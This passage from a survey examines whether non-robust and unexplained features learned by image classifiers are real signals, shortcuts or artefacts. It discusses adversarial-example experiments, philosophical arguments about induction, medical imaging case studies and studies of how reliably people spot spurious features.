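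The second network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 shows that it learned something predictive, which is a good answer to the charge that the features are worthless. But a green background, which is a shortcut, passed from one network to the next as easily as a sound feature would have, so a reviewer cannot tell from the accuracy alone which kind the network learned.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised a separate doubt about the random targets. Altering a picture of a dog until a network calls it a cat may add faint cat features that people can see. Suppose that a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an adversary can move it by 0.1. Random relabelling reduces its correlation with the label to zero, but the alteration then pushes it slightly towards the new label in every picture, and a network can learn from this faint but consistent cue. To measure this leakage, Goh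 trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It scored 23.5% with random targets, and a more powerful classifier might have found more leakage. With fixed targets it scored only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing.

The 63.3% therefore overstates what non-robust features can do alone, and the 43.7% is better evidence. Engstrom and colleagues included fixed targets partly to rule out leakage. They add that networks trained this way learn more from non-robust features than from visible features. Nakkiran's repetition supports this for only one kind of attack. With a limit on the overall size of each alteration, the new network gave the correct class for 33.2% of normal pictures and the class implied by the misleading labels for 27.3%. With a limit on the change to each pixel, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, so the network learned more from visible features.

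### Bugs in a single model

Some changes to a picture fool a model without involving any useful feature. Nakkiran searched for changes that would fool one network but not ten others that had the same design and training data but different random starting points. These changes fooled the first network 98.6% of the time. They carried over to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. When Nakkiran trained a network on the changed pictures with fixed targets, it scored 2.5% on normal pictures, so it had learned nothing useful from the changes. Engstrom and colleagues accept the result and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

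Crawford and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement by training four more copies of a model from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. They calculate how far the average moves when an altered picture replaces the original, then divide this by the typical distance between the predictions for normal pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means the copies respond to the alteration roughly as they would to a real change of class. A score near 0 means they hardly respond, so the alteration exploits a bug in one particular model.

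For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when no pixel could change by more than 1/255 of its range. The share fell to 15% at a limit of 5/255 and to 0.2% at 8/255. So very small changes tend to exploit bugs, while larger ones mostly alter features that other copies of the model have also learned.

Ordinary image edits help to separate bugs from useful non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured pictures that attacks had altered. The model returned to its original answer on 86% of the pictures built to exploit bugs, but kept the false label on 95% of those from ordinary attacks. A training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low under small changes also reduced the share of attacks scoring below 0.1 at 1/255 from 64% to 28%, though it did not make the features harder to alter. A developer can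 therefore remove some of a model's bugs without losing the non-robust features that help it predict.

### What non-robust features may consist of

These experiments show that useful, non-robust features exist but say little about what they are. Goh constructed two kinds from simple sums of pixels. An ensemble adds up many fragile features that are almost useless individually. If 100 uncorrelated features each have a correlation of 0.08 with the label, to take invented numbers, their rescaled sum has a correlation of √100 × 0.08 = 0.8. A reviewer who judged the hundred one at a time would probably discard them all. (Buckner describes ensembles as robust, but Goh's are non-robust.)

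A containment mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. For example, suppose one pixel equals the label and another is 0.1 or −0.1 at random. Adding ten times the second pixel to the first and rescaling gives a mixture with a usefulness of 1/√2, about 0.71. Shifting both pixels by 0.2 against the label lowers this to (0.8 − 2)/√2, about −0.85. The mixture therefore counts as useful and non-robust, though all its usefulness comes from the robust pixel. Goh considers this a flaw in the definition. Engstrom and colleagues agree that the definition allows containments but point out that these cannot explain the fixed-target result. An attack would flip only the useless part, so a new network would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong class.

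Non-robust features may also be fragments of things that people can name, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) trained networks on altered pictures with fixed targets, then tested them on pictures rebuilt to contain only robust features. If robust and non-robust features had nothing in common, the networks should have done worse than chance, because their training labels contradicted the visible content. They scored between 22% and 24% on nine classes of ImageNet pictures, where guessing gives 11%. On CIFAR-10 they scored only between 11% and 14%, which is much weaker evidence. Where the two kinds of feature do overlap, a pattern that looks like noise may be part of how the model recognises a cat, and a reviewer who removed it would damage a useful feature.

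*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that adversarial examples arise from how a network stores its features. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in its activations, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates every feature that overlaps with it. If an attacker raises fifty unrelated features by 0.1 each, and each overlaps with a target feature by 0.2, the target rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1. The resulting pattern looks like noise because the fifty features are related only by where the network stores them.

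Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to attack on small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 neurons. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training networks to resist attack reduced superposition. Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a full-sized network, so for a real image classifier they could test only whether robustness reduces it. Their evidence was indirect, since they found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately, which suggests that features overlap less in those networks. If they are right, some patterns that nobody can interpret are side effects of packing together features that people would understand.

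### Usefulness under other conditions

A feature is useful on a stated distribution, and all the scores so far come from test pictures that resemble the training pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should also work for other learning methods. They compared an ordinary classifier, which learns from labels, with three methods that learn from unlabelled pictures by matching different versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, or removing noise. They trained all four on pictures containing only non-robust features taken from an ordinary classifier, and used a simple classifier to test how well the learned features predicted the labels. They then divided each score by the same method's score with normal pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.31 for non-robust features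 and 0.79 for robust features.

Li and colleagues show that non-robust features are hard to learn without labels, but they don't show whether these features fail in use. Their conclusion that the features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning therefore goes too far. A method that never sees labels is unlikely to record a faint pattern just because it correlates with a label, so it could miss a feature that predicts well on new pictures.

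In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary networks with networks trained to resist adversarial changes on five sets of small medical images. The resistant networks, which rely mainly on robust features, scored 2 to 12 percentage points lower than the ordinary ones on normal test images. But when blur, noise, compression and similar corruptions degraded the images, the resistant networks scored 8 to 33 points higher on four of the five sets. On one set of eye scans, the ordinary network fell from 82.9% on normal images to 27.7% on corrupted ones, while the resistant network fell from 72.6% to 60.9%.

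By the generalizability criterion, the same non-robust features could be sound in a clinic with clean images and spurious in one with poor equipment. The size of the gap may differ in practice, because the corruptions were artificial and the ordinary networks were not specifically trained to handle them.

### Artefacts

Much of this dispute is about whether a non-robust feature is a real pattern in the data or a mistake in the model. Buckner argues for a third possibility, that it could be an artefact, which is a systematic pattern that arises when an instrument or processing method interacts with the world. Artefacts carry information, so a model can use them to predict, but they mislead anyone who doesn't know where they come from.

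The Doppler effect is a familiar example. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. Someone who understands the effect can calculate the train's speed from the shift, and weather radar measures the motion of rain in the same way. A naive listener might instead conclude that the horn has changed its note.

A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding sine waves. If the signal jumps from −1 to 1, the sum peaks at about 1.18. The excess above 1, called the Gibbs overshoot, is about 9% of the jump. Adding more waves moves the peak closer to the jump but doesn't remove the overshoot. With 125 waves instead of 5, the peak is 25 times closer and almost exactly as high. The overshoot reliably indicates where the signal jumps but gives the wrong value for the signal's height. It could help someone time a heartbeat but seriously mislead someone who needs the heart's voltage to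 set a pacemaker.

Whether something is an artefact can therefore depend on the purpose. Photographers usually treat lens flare as a fault, but J. J. Abrams wanted it in his first *Star Trek* film. The superposition account fits Buckner's category well, because the noise-like patterns would come from how a network processes its input and would still carry information about the label. Gorton and Lewis do not make this connection.

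Buckner also considers a causal test, which is whether a feature has the power to bring about changes. On a cycling route in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably gave Buckner a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. The aura predicted the forest perfectly, but treating the migraine would not have changed the trees. Buckner suggests that passing the test is good evidence that a feature is real, but allows that the test may be too strict as a requirement. It would be too strict for diagnosis, because even pneumonia's white patch fails it.

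The resulting scheme sorts features in three steps. The first uses standard checks on held-out data to separate features that predict reliably from those that do not. The second separates the predictive features that people can understand from those they cannot. The third divides the features that people cannot understand into artefacts and real patterns that only non-human processing can detect. Artefacts remain more suspect until someone explains their origin.

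The scheme has no category for confounders. A hospital's metal token predicts pneumonia on held-out images and is easy for people to recognise, so the first two cuts classify it as predictive and interpretable, and it never reaches the third. A faint trace of the hospital's scanner would reach the third cut, but a reviewer who classified it as an artefact would still not know whether it predicts pneumonia at another hospital.

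### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

Choosing between familiar and unfamiliar features raises an old problem about induction, reasoning from observed cases to new ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Everyone expects emeralds to be green after t, although the second claim implies that they will be blue.

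It is hard to say why people prefer green to grue. The definition of grue mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" could object to green on the same grounds, because they could define it as grue before t and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that people prefer green because the word is entrenched in their practices, which may be a historical accident.

A reviewer faces the same problem with the stars and moons of Geirhos and colleagues, because no score on the original layout could show that shape is a better feature than position. Nakkiran makes a similar point against Ilyas and colleagues' definition, arguing that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on the whole data distribution.

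W. V. Quine gave a more reassuring answer than Goodman's. Evolution shaped people's sense of which things are alike, and tracking those likenesses helped their ancestors survive, so people have some reason to trust the features that seem natural to them. Buckner accepts this but points out that it does not count against other features. Quine expected mature sciences to replace the inherited sense of similarity with whatever features supported the most successful theories. Non-robust features are unnatural in Quine's sense, because people do not respond to them, but they might still support good predictions.

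Buckner gives protein folding as an example. On its first entry in a prediction competition, DeepMind's AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that networks may succeed at this task by using complex patterns spread along the whole molecule. Like non-robust features, these patterns would be predictive but hard for people to grasp.

Quine's argument supports human judgement most where ancestral experience is relevant, as with ripe fruit or animals in grass. It offers much less support for judgements about X-rays and proteins, which no ancestor had to interpret. In these fields, a feature's unfamiliarity is weak evidence that it is a shortcut, but the argument gives no reason to trust the feature either.

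### Agreement between models

Triangulation, which Buckner borrows from sociology, is one way to identify artefacts without understanding them. No single survey method is fully reliable, so sociologists ask the same question in several ways and put more trust in an answer that recurs. A developer could likewise train many kinds of model on the same data. A feature that appears in all of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one.

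Suppose a method has a 90% chance of finding a pattern that is in the data and a 30% chance of producing a given artefact. If five independent methods all find a feature, the odds that it is in the data rather than an artefact increase by a factor of (0.9/0.3)⁵ = 243. But a confounder's effect is also in the data, and each method is as likely to find it as a core feature. The odds that the feature is a core feature rather than a confounder's effect therefore stay the same (the factor is (0.9/0.9)⁵ = 1), however many methods agree.

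The factor of 243 also depends on the methods being independent, and related networks are not. Li and colleagues found that attacks carried over well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between ways of learning, even when the architecture stayed the same. Five architectures trained with labels may therefore provide little more evidence than one. Buckner recognises that a developer cannot know what to vary until someone knows which design choices produce which artefacts.

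| What differs between the models | What agreement counts against | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting point | A bug in one trained model | An artefact of the architecture or learning method, or a confounder |
| Architecture | An artefact of one architecture | An artefact of the learning method, or a confounder |
| Learning method | An artefact of one method | A confounder in the shared data |
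| Source of the data | A confounder found at one source | A confounder that all the sources share |

Disagreement between models is also ambiguous. Engstrom and colleagues note that only certain architectures might be able to learn some features that generalise well, so discarding every feature that a second model missed could remove useful ones. Even repeated runs of the same method can find different features, as happens with sparse autoencoder latents.

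The asthma rule is a real case of two very different methods learning the same misleading feature. The rule-learning system of the 1990s and Caruana and colleagues' additive model both learned it from data on patients in the same project. Records from other hospitals would have exposed the problem only if those hospitals had treated asthmatics differently.

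## Medical images: experts facing a signal they could not explain

Several models can use the same feature because they all learned the same confounder from shared data. Telling such a feature from a sign of disease requires people who know both the disease and how clinics produce their images. Medical researchers have shown real features to such experts, and in some cases later work has supported or changed the experts' first judgement.

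### Fifteen features before a panel

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, describe a four-step procedure they developed at Google and applied to eight prediction tasks on photographs of the front of the eye, photographs of the retina, and chest X-rays. Doctors already do some of these tasks, such as spotting a cataract, but cannot do others, such as telling from a photograph of the eye whether a patient's blood sugar is high.

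The first step is to train a classifier and check that it works on held-out images. Lang and colleagues aimed for an AUC of about 0.8, but four of the eight classifiers fell short. The lowest AUC was 0.702, for high blood sugar.

In the second step, they train an image generator, StylEx. An encoder compresses each image into a short code, and the generator rebuilds the image from that code. Training minimises L_adv + 0.1·L_rec + 0.1·L_cls. The first term is small when the rebuilt image passes for a real one, the second when it resembles the original, and the third when the classifier gives both images the same prediction. Because of the third term, the generator has to reproduce whatever the classifier uses, even if a person would not notice its absence.

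In the third step, the researchers searched the generator's 5,952 internal controls, each of which changes some aspect of the image. They discarded the first 2,048, which tended to make coarse and unrealistic changes. They turned each of the others up and down in 1,000 images and counted how often the classifier's predicted probability moved by more than 0.15. To pass, a control generally had to cause a shift that large in about 10% of the images of both classes, or 20% of one, and its effect had to be consistent in direction. Across the eight classifiers, 42 controls passed.

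The last step was a review by a panel, which for chest X-rays consisted of a radiologist, two machine-learning engineers, two epidemiologists, a specialist in human-computer interaction and a scientist with experience across medical fields. Two ophthalmologists replaced the radiologist for the eye images. For each feature, the panel saw five animated images that showed the feature growing and shrinking along with the prediction. The clinicians described what they saw, the social scientists added comments, and everyone searched the literature before a joint discussion. The panel had time for only 15 of the 42 features.

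| The classifier predicts | More strongly when the image shows | The panel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes running inward from the edge of the lens | Known sign |
| Cataract | A dimmer red reflection from the retina | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Fainter blood vessels on the white of the eye | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Probable confounder: sex and age |
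| High blood sugar | A thinner pale ring around the cornea | Probable selection effect: the sickest patients had left the programme |
| High blood sugar | Paler eyelid margins | Possible discovery: disease of the eyelid's oil glands |
| High blood pressure | Narrower retinal arteries | Known sign |
| Smoking | Wider retinal veins | Known sign, hard to separate from heart disease |
| Male sex | More visible vessels behind the retina | Unexplained, and the reverse of earlier findings |
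| Abnormal chest X-ray | An enlarged left ventricle | Known sign |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | A wider central chest or more prominent aorta | Known sign |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | A darker film | Probable confounder: portable machines |
| Black race | More conspicuous bones | Unresolved: nutrition, environment or other causes that the data do not record |
| Black race | Lower collarbones | Probable confounder: the patient's position |
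| Black race | Smaller upper lungs | Probable confounder: unequal diagnosis of lung disease |

The verdict on eyeliner has the best support. The researchers had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and thickening the eyeliner raised its prediction that the patient was female. Women of reproductive age often have low haemoglobin, so the classifier was using eyeliner as a proxy for sex. Someone who removed the feature at first sight would have been right, because it would mislead the classifier about a woman who wears no make-up. A clinic that wants to use sex can take it from the patient's record.

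Film darkness is a harder case. Staff usually take portable X-rays at the bedside when patients are too ill to stand, and the exposure of these films varies more. (Lang and colleagues report overexposure in their results but underexposure in their abstract.) Darkness would still predict illness in a hospital with the same practices, so removing it could lower accuracy there while protecting patients elsewhere. Lang and colleagues suggest training separate models for portable and standard films.

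The paler eyelid margins are the clearest candidate for a discovery. Disease of the oil glands in the eyelid is more common in people with diabetes, and it could plausibly change the margin's colour. But the panel also listed make-up, medication and irritants as possible causes, and the feature came from the weakest of the eight classifiers. Nobody on the project tested the explanation or measured how much accuracy the classifier would lose without the feature.

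### Explanations that fit either direction

The pale ring around the cornea shows how easily an expert can explain a feature. The ophthalmologists first saw it without knowing whether it raised or lowered the prediction. They reasoned that the ring comes with age and that control of diabetes worsens with age, so a thicker ring should mean higher blood sugar. But a thicker ring lowered the prediction. Researchers who knew the dataset then told the panel that the screening programme referred its sickest patients elsewhere, which left a healthier group of older patients. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease against age supported this explanation.

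The collarbones were a similar case. They sit higher on portable films, and the panel expected Black patients to have more portable films because they are more often in hospital. High collarbones should then have raised the predicted probability that a patient was Black, but they lowered it. In this dataset, 75.9% of White patients' images came from the view that portable machines use, compared with 68.9% of Black patients' images. This difference may explain the result, but Lang and colleagues still call for further investigation.

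In both cases the experts had a sensible medical reason for an effect opposite to the real one. A plausible mechanism is therefore weak evidence that a feature is sound, especially if the reviewer knows the direction of the effect before looking for one. Learning how the clinic had collected its patients and images did more to correct the panel than studying the images further.

Lang and colleagues also found an unspecified number of features that the experts could see changing but could not clearly describe or explain. One expert in each field had chosen the 15 features partly because they were clear and physiologically realistic, so the panel mostly avoided this problem. Seven of the 15 were known signs, but the proportion could be much lower among the 27 features the panel did not discuss.

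### Looking for confounders in generated X-rays

Radiologists tend to agree more about tubes and wires than about subtle signs of illness. *Reconstruction of patient-specific confounders in AI-based radiologic image interpretation using generative pretraining* (Han, Žigutytė and colleagues, 2023) describes DiffChest, a model that classifies and generates chest X-rays. DiffChest starts with an X-ray that doesn't show a given disease, shifts its internal code for that X-ray in the direction that raises the classifier's predicted probability of the disease, and generates the corresponding image. Anything else that appears along with the disease is a possible confounder.

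A radiologist with twelve years' experience examined the generated films and found catheters, drainage tubes, wires that surgeons use to close the breastbone, and signs of other illnesses. Three radiologists then looked for the same things in real films. They found at least one sign of treatment in 24 of 30 films labelled with heart insufficiency, 12 of 30 labelled with fluid around the lung, and 5 of 30 labelled with a collapsed lung.

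Fleiss' kappa measures the readers' agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For traces of treatment, it was at least 0.73 in every category. For signs of other illness, it ranged from 0.36 to 0.77, apart from one category with only nine films.

These figures concern whether something is present in a film. The three readers did not have to judge whether a model should rely on it. That judgement is easy for a catheter, as it is for the chest drains in pneumothorax films. It is much less clear for lung congestion, which appeared when DiffChest added an enlarged heart. A failing heart can cause congestion, so a reviewer who removed congestion as a confounder might discard valid evidence. Generated films can at least show whether a model confuses the two findings. When the tool in *RoentMod* added one disease to normal chest X-rays, existing models also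 raised their predictions for other diseases.

### Beer drinking and knee X-rays

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. No expert expects to find either trait in a knee. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports.

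The researchers attributed the result to differences in equipment and clinical site, among other things. The same models could predict the year an X-ray was taken. Some of the signal may have come from the patients, since sex and body weight affect how a knee looks and are related to what people drink. Sex would still be a confounder, even though it is a real property of the patient.

Rejecting the whole prediction at first sight would have lost nothing and prevented a false discovery, but removing one suspicious feature would have achieved little. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that attempts to eliminate the biases were only marginally successful because the networks learned patterns they had not used before. Hill and colleagues caution that a network's ability to learn a variable such as the year does not prove that it uses that variable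 for another task, which also limits their own result.

Beer was an easy case because everyone knew the answer. If the target had been plausible, such as the future course of arthritis, an AUC of 0.73 might have looked like a finding.

### Race in chest X-rays

Radiologists generally believed that they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray and that race had little bearing on how they read one. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. When they trained on one collection of chest X-rays and tested on another, the AUC for identifying Black patients was between 0.96 and 0.98. Networks could also predict race from X-rays of the hand and neck and, less accurately, from mammograms.

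The team then tested the explanations experts would think of first. If a factor explained the result, it should predict race well by itself, or the network should do much worse without it.

| Suspected explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from these two alone | 0.61, against 0.81 from mammograms |
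| Disease | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | At most 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | Predict race from all of them | At most 0.65 |
| Bone density | Clip the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.96 and 0.94 in two collections |

The networks also remained accurate when trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. They still performed well on images filtered to leave only fine texture, which the radiologists on the team could not recognize as X-rays. In most cases, they did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. However, the AUC was 0.75 after training on data with an equal distribution of diseases, which fits less well with the other results. Disease may therefore contribute more than the diagnoses alone suggest.

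Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate a feature responsible for the predictions, and they concluded that removing racial information might be impossible. Blurring reduced the networks' accuracy only when it was heavy enough to badly degrade the picture. A developer who blurred images that heavily would have lost much of the detail that a diagnosis needs.

Later work partly explained the signal. Gichoya and colleagues had argued that the networks did not depend on local differences in how hospitals take images. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) found that technical settings for taking and processing the images did influence the predictions in two widely used datasets, partly because of biases in the original clinical data. The two results are compatible because settings can vary from patient to patient on the same machine.

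Lotter also used the discovery to reduce a bias reported in earlier studies, which had shown that chest X-ray models miss disease more often in underserved groups. He applied a calibration that corrected for the technical differences without using any demographic information, and nobody had to find and delete a "race feature".

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, go further and conclude that non-biological confounders largely drive the prediction of race. Their system compares two sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. They applied it to X-rays that a network had confidently classified as coming from White or Asian patients. It mostly reported differences in medical devices, such as the position of a catheter tip, and in how normal the X-rays looked. Seven of the ten leading descriptions of the Asian patients' X-rays emphasised normality, while none did for the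 White patients.

This evidence is weaker than Lotter's. The system's leading description was right only 47% of the time on a benchmark with known answers, and it can describe only what words can express. It also compares images without changing them, so it cannot show that the network used the catheters. In Lang and colleagues' experiment, altering the bones in an image did change a network's prediction of race. But Gichoya and colleagues' networks did almost as well when the brightest parts of the image, including bone, were clipped. A network may therefore use bones when they are visible and other clues when they are not, and no single explanation accounts for all of these results.

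Whether diagnostic models use race is a further question. *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (Trafton, 2024) reports that when the same research group later compared many models, those best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. This is a reason to measure errors for each group, as Gichoya and colleagues recommend, though this correlation does not show that racial information caused the gaps.

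### Knee pain that standard readings missed

A signal that experts cannot see may also be medically important. Doctors grade knee arthritis by the damage visible on an X-ray, but patients from underserved groups tend to report more pain than others with the same grade. One possible explanation was that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress.

Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict patients' reported pain instead of a doctor's grade. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes the result as a way to reduce unexplained racial disparities in pain. The X-rays evidently contained information about pain that the standard grades left out, which is evidence against the idea that all of the additional pain came from causes that X-rays don't show.

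The choice of training target made this possible. Training a network to copy doctors' grades would not have pushed it to learn anything the grades omit. A reviewer who kept only the features doctors use for grading would also have removed the new information, and the patients whose pain the grades already underestimated would have lost the most.

The beer experiment still calls for caution, because a clinic's equipment could be related to its patients' pain as well as to their drinking. A network that can recognise race in an X-ray could also narrow a racial gap in pain scores simply by predicting more pain for Black patients. The case that the network has found a sign within the knee is therefore strongest if its predictions also track pain among patients of the same race at the same clinic.

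### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

In January 2026, researchers traced an unexplained biomedical prediction, based on blood data rather than images, to a feature that people can measure. Prima Mente, a neuroscience company, had trained a model called Pleiades on DNA fragments that circulate outside cells, and used it to detect Alzheimer's disease. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, described the model as analysing changes in methylation, the chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active. Methylation was the obvious candidate for the signal, but the model could have been using many others. According to Goodfire, Prima Mente needed to narrow them down before it could validate a specific biomarker and seek regulatory approval.

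*Life Sciences* reports that Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, examined Pleiades and found that it relied mainly on patterns in the length of the DNA fragments. To test this, Goodfire trained a much simpler model using only measurements of fragment length. Goodfire reports that this model had an AUC of 0.78 and also worked on an independent group of patients.

The second model shows that fragment length predicts the disease without the rest of Pleiades, which is stronger evidence than a description of the first model would have been. A reviewer who expected the signal to be methylation and removed everything else as a technical by-product would have removed the model's main signal. Identifying the signal also gave the company something a laboratory can measure directly.

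Knowing that the feature is fragment length does not fully explain why it predicts Alzheimer's disease. The disease might change which cells die or how enzymes cut their DNA. But fragment length also depends on how a laboratory handles blood, since white cells that break open during storage release long pieces of DNA into the sample. If the patients' blood had been stored longer than the healthy volunteers' blood, fragment length would separate the two groups for a reason unrelated to the disease. Success on an independent group is evidence against this explanation only if storage times in that group did not differ in the same way.

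## How reliably people recognise spurious features

In two cases, the panel that reviewed Google's eye and chest features gave a sensible medical reason for an effect that turned out to run in the opposite direction. Such cases show that reviewers make mistakes, but not how often or which kind they tend to make. A reviewer can keep a shortcut (wrong retention) or remove a sound feature (wrong removal), and someone who rarely makes one of these errors may often make the other. Several larger studies have asked many people to judge features or whole models. They provide a good deal of evidence on wrong retention and very little on wrong removal.

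### How researchers put the question

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to judge 1,160 features of an image classifier. They chose 232 ImageNet classes and, for each class, the five neurons in the classifier's last hidden layer that contributed most to predicting it. For each neuron, a worker saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of the region it responded to, and copies of the images altered to activate it more strongly, along with the class's name, definition and some example photographs. The worker then said whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each feature, and Singla and Feizi labelled it core if most of them chose the main object and spurious otherwise. This gave 1,000 core features and 160 spurious ones.

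The form had no "I do not know" option. Workers could rate their confidence from 1 to 5, but the majority vote decided the label regardless of these ratings. Two of the three answers counted as spurious and the third did not, so five votes could not tie and every feature got a label. If none of the five workers could tell what a neuron responds to and all picked at random, each would have a 2/3 chance of picking a spurious answer, and the feature would have a 79% chance (192/243) of being labelled spurious. Real workers probably don't guess so evenly, but the labels still don't separate features that workers recognised as background from features they could not make out. The written reasons that workers had to give might separate them.

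In a follow-up task, workers compared images that excited a spurious neuron very strongly with images that excited it less, and said whether the heatmaps picked out the same thing in both sets. This time they could express doubt by answering that one of the sets was unclear. For 152 of the 160 neurons, most workers chose "same". Singla and Feizi had also made the task easier by using a network trained to resist adversarial changes, whose neurons people find easier to interpret. That choice probably excluded many of the non-robust features that people would have had most trouble judging.

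Heatmaps are little help with a feature that has no location, such as the zoom of a photograph. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, here 10 or 32, and rebuilds the image from them. Training encourages the numbers to vary independently, in the hope that each will represent one property. Müller and colleagues rank the numbers by how well they separate the classes, then vary each of the top few from its lowest value to its highest, holding the others fixed, and show the reviewer how the rebuilt image changes. In a collection of lemon photographs, one number controlled the zoom. Bad lemons mostly appeared in close-up and good ones at a distance, a pattern nobody seems to have noticed before.

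Müller and colleagues have the reviewer label each property as either a valid feature or a shortcut, and they describe no third option for properties that combine the two. In a set of COVID-19 X-rays, one number controlled both the patient's position, which is a shortcut, and the appearance of the lungs, which matters for the diagnosis. Any single label for this number would either keep the shortcut or discard useful information about the lungs. Müller and colleagues expect reviewers to make this judgement "effortlessly", but they report no experiment with reviewers. In all six of their datasets the shortcut was among the three most predictive numbers, so a reviewer who looked at those three would see it, but might not judge it correctly.

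Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, came closest to letting people answer "I do not know". A network's last layer normally scores each class using all of the network's features, of which their ImageNet model had 2,048. They refitted this layer with a penalty that drives most of its weights to zero, which left only 20 to 30 features per class and reduced accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%.

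To look for shortcuts, Wong and colleagues showed workers six images, three from each of two classes that shared a feature, and asked whether the images had a prominent pattern in common. Workers who said yes described the pattern and said, for each class, whether it belonged to the object or to its surroundings. Workers who said no skipped those questions, so a feature that most workers could not make out got no verdict. The researchers also discarded blank answers and dropped workers who left more than 80% of their tasks blank. This is a reasonable precaution against careless work, but it treats honest doubt as missing data. The features without a verdict stay in the model, and a developer still has to decide what to do with them.

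### Recognising a feature and judging it

A reviewer has to understand a display before judging the feature behind it. Wong and colleagues tested whether people understand such displays by showing workers five features that a model used to recognise a class, with their weights but without the class's name. Workers then chose which of three photographs the model had scored as most likely to belong to that class. They were right in 63.0% of tasks when the model had a sparse last layer and in 35.6% when it had an ordinary one. Guessing would give 33.3%, so seeing five features of an ordinary model barely helped workers predict its output.

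A few features make up only a small part of an ordinary model. Wong and colleagues kept only the ten largest weights per class in the last layer of an adversarially trained network. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 29.0% with an ordinary last layer and from 60.0% to 45.8% with a sparse one. The same concern applies to Singla and Feizi's study, which examined five neurons per class. They found more spurious features at the fourth and fifth ranks than at higher ranks, and suggest that a thorough review should go beyond the top five.

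People can see that a feature is present in an image without recognising that it is misleading. Switching off a single feature corrected about a quarter of one model's errors. Wong and colleagues showed workers 1,330 of these misclassified images, without labels, along with pictures of two features. One was the feature that most favoured the correct class, and the other was either the feature behind the error or a random one. Workers said that the feature behind the error matched the image in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for random features. In 60.1% of cases, they thought it matched better than the feature for the correct class. A reviewer who checks only whether a feature is in the image would therefore tend to keep the one that caused the error.

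### Fifty-four testers and a dog classifier

Developers often have to judge a whole model rather than one feature. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. The model classified dogs into ten breeds. Testers saw photographs, the model's predictions and heatmaps, then rated whether the model was ready for customers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

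One version of the model was sound. Another had learned from pictures in which every breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and blue sky for chihuahuas. Other versions had been trained on random labels, had a scrambled last layer, or had to classify breeds they had never seen. The testers firmly rejected these other versions, but mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. They had to rely more on the heatmaps to judge the background version, because its test pictures had the backgrounds it had learned.

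Most testers noticed that these heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, yet they did not convincingly reject the model. The average ratings depended on which of three common methods had produced the heatmap:

| Heatmap method | Sound model | Model that relies on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

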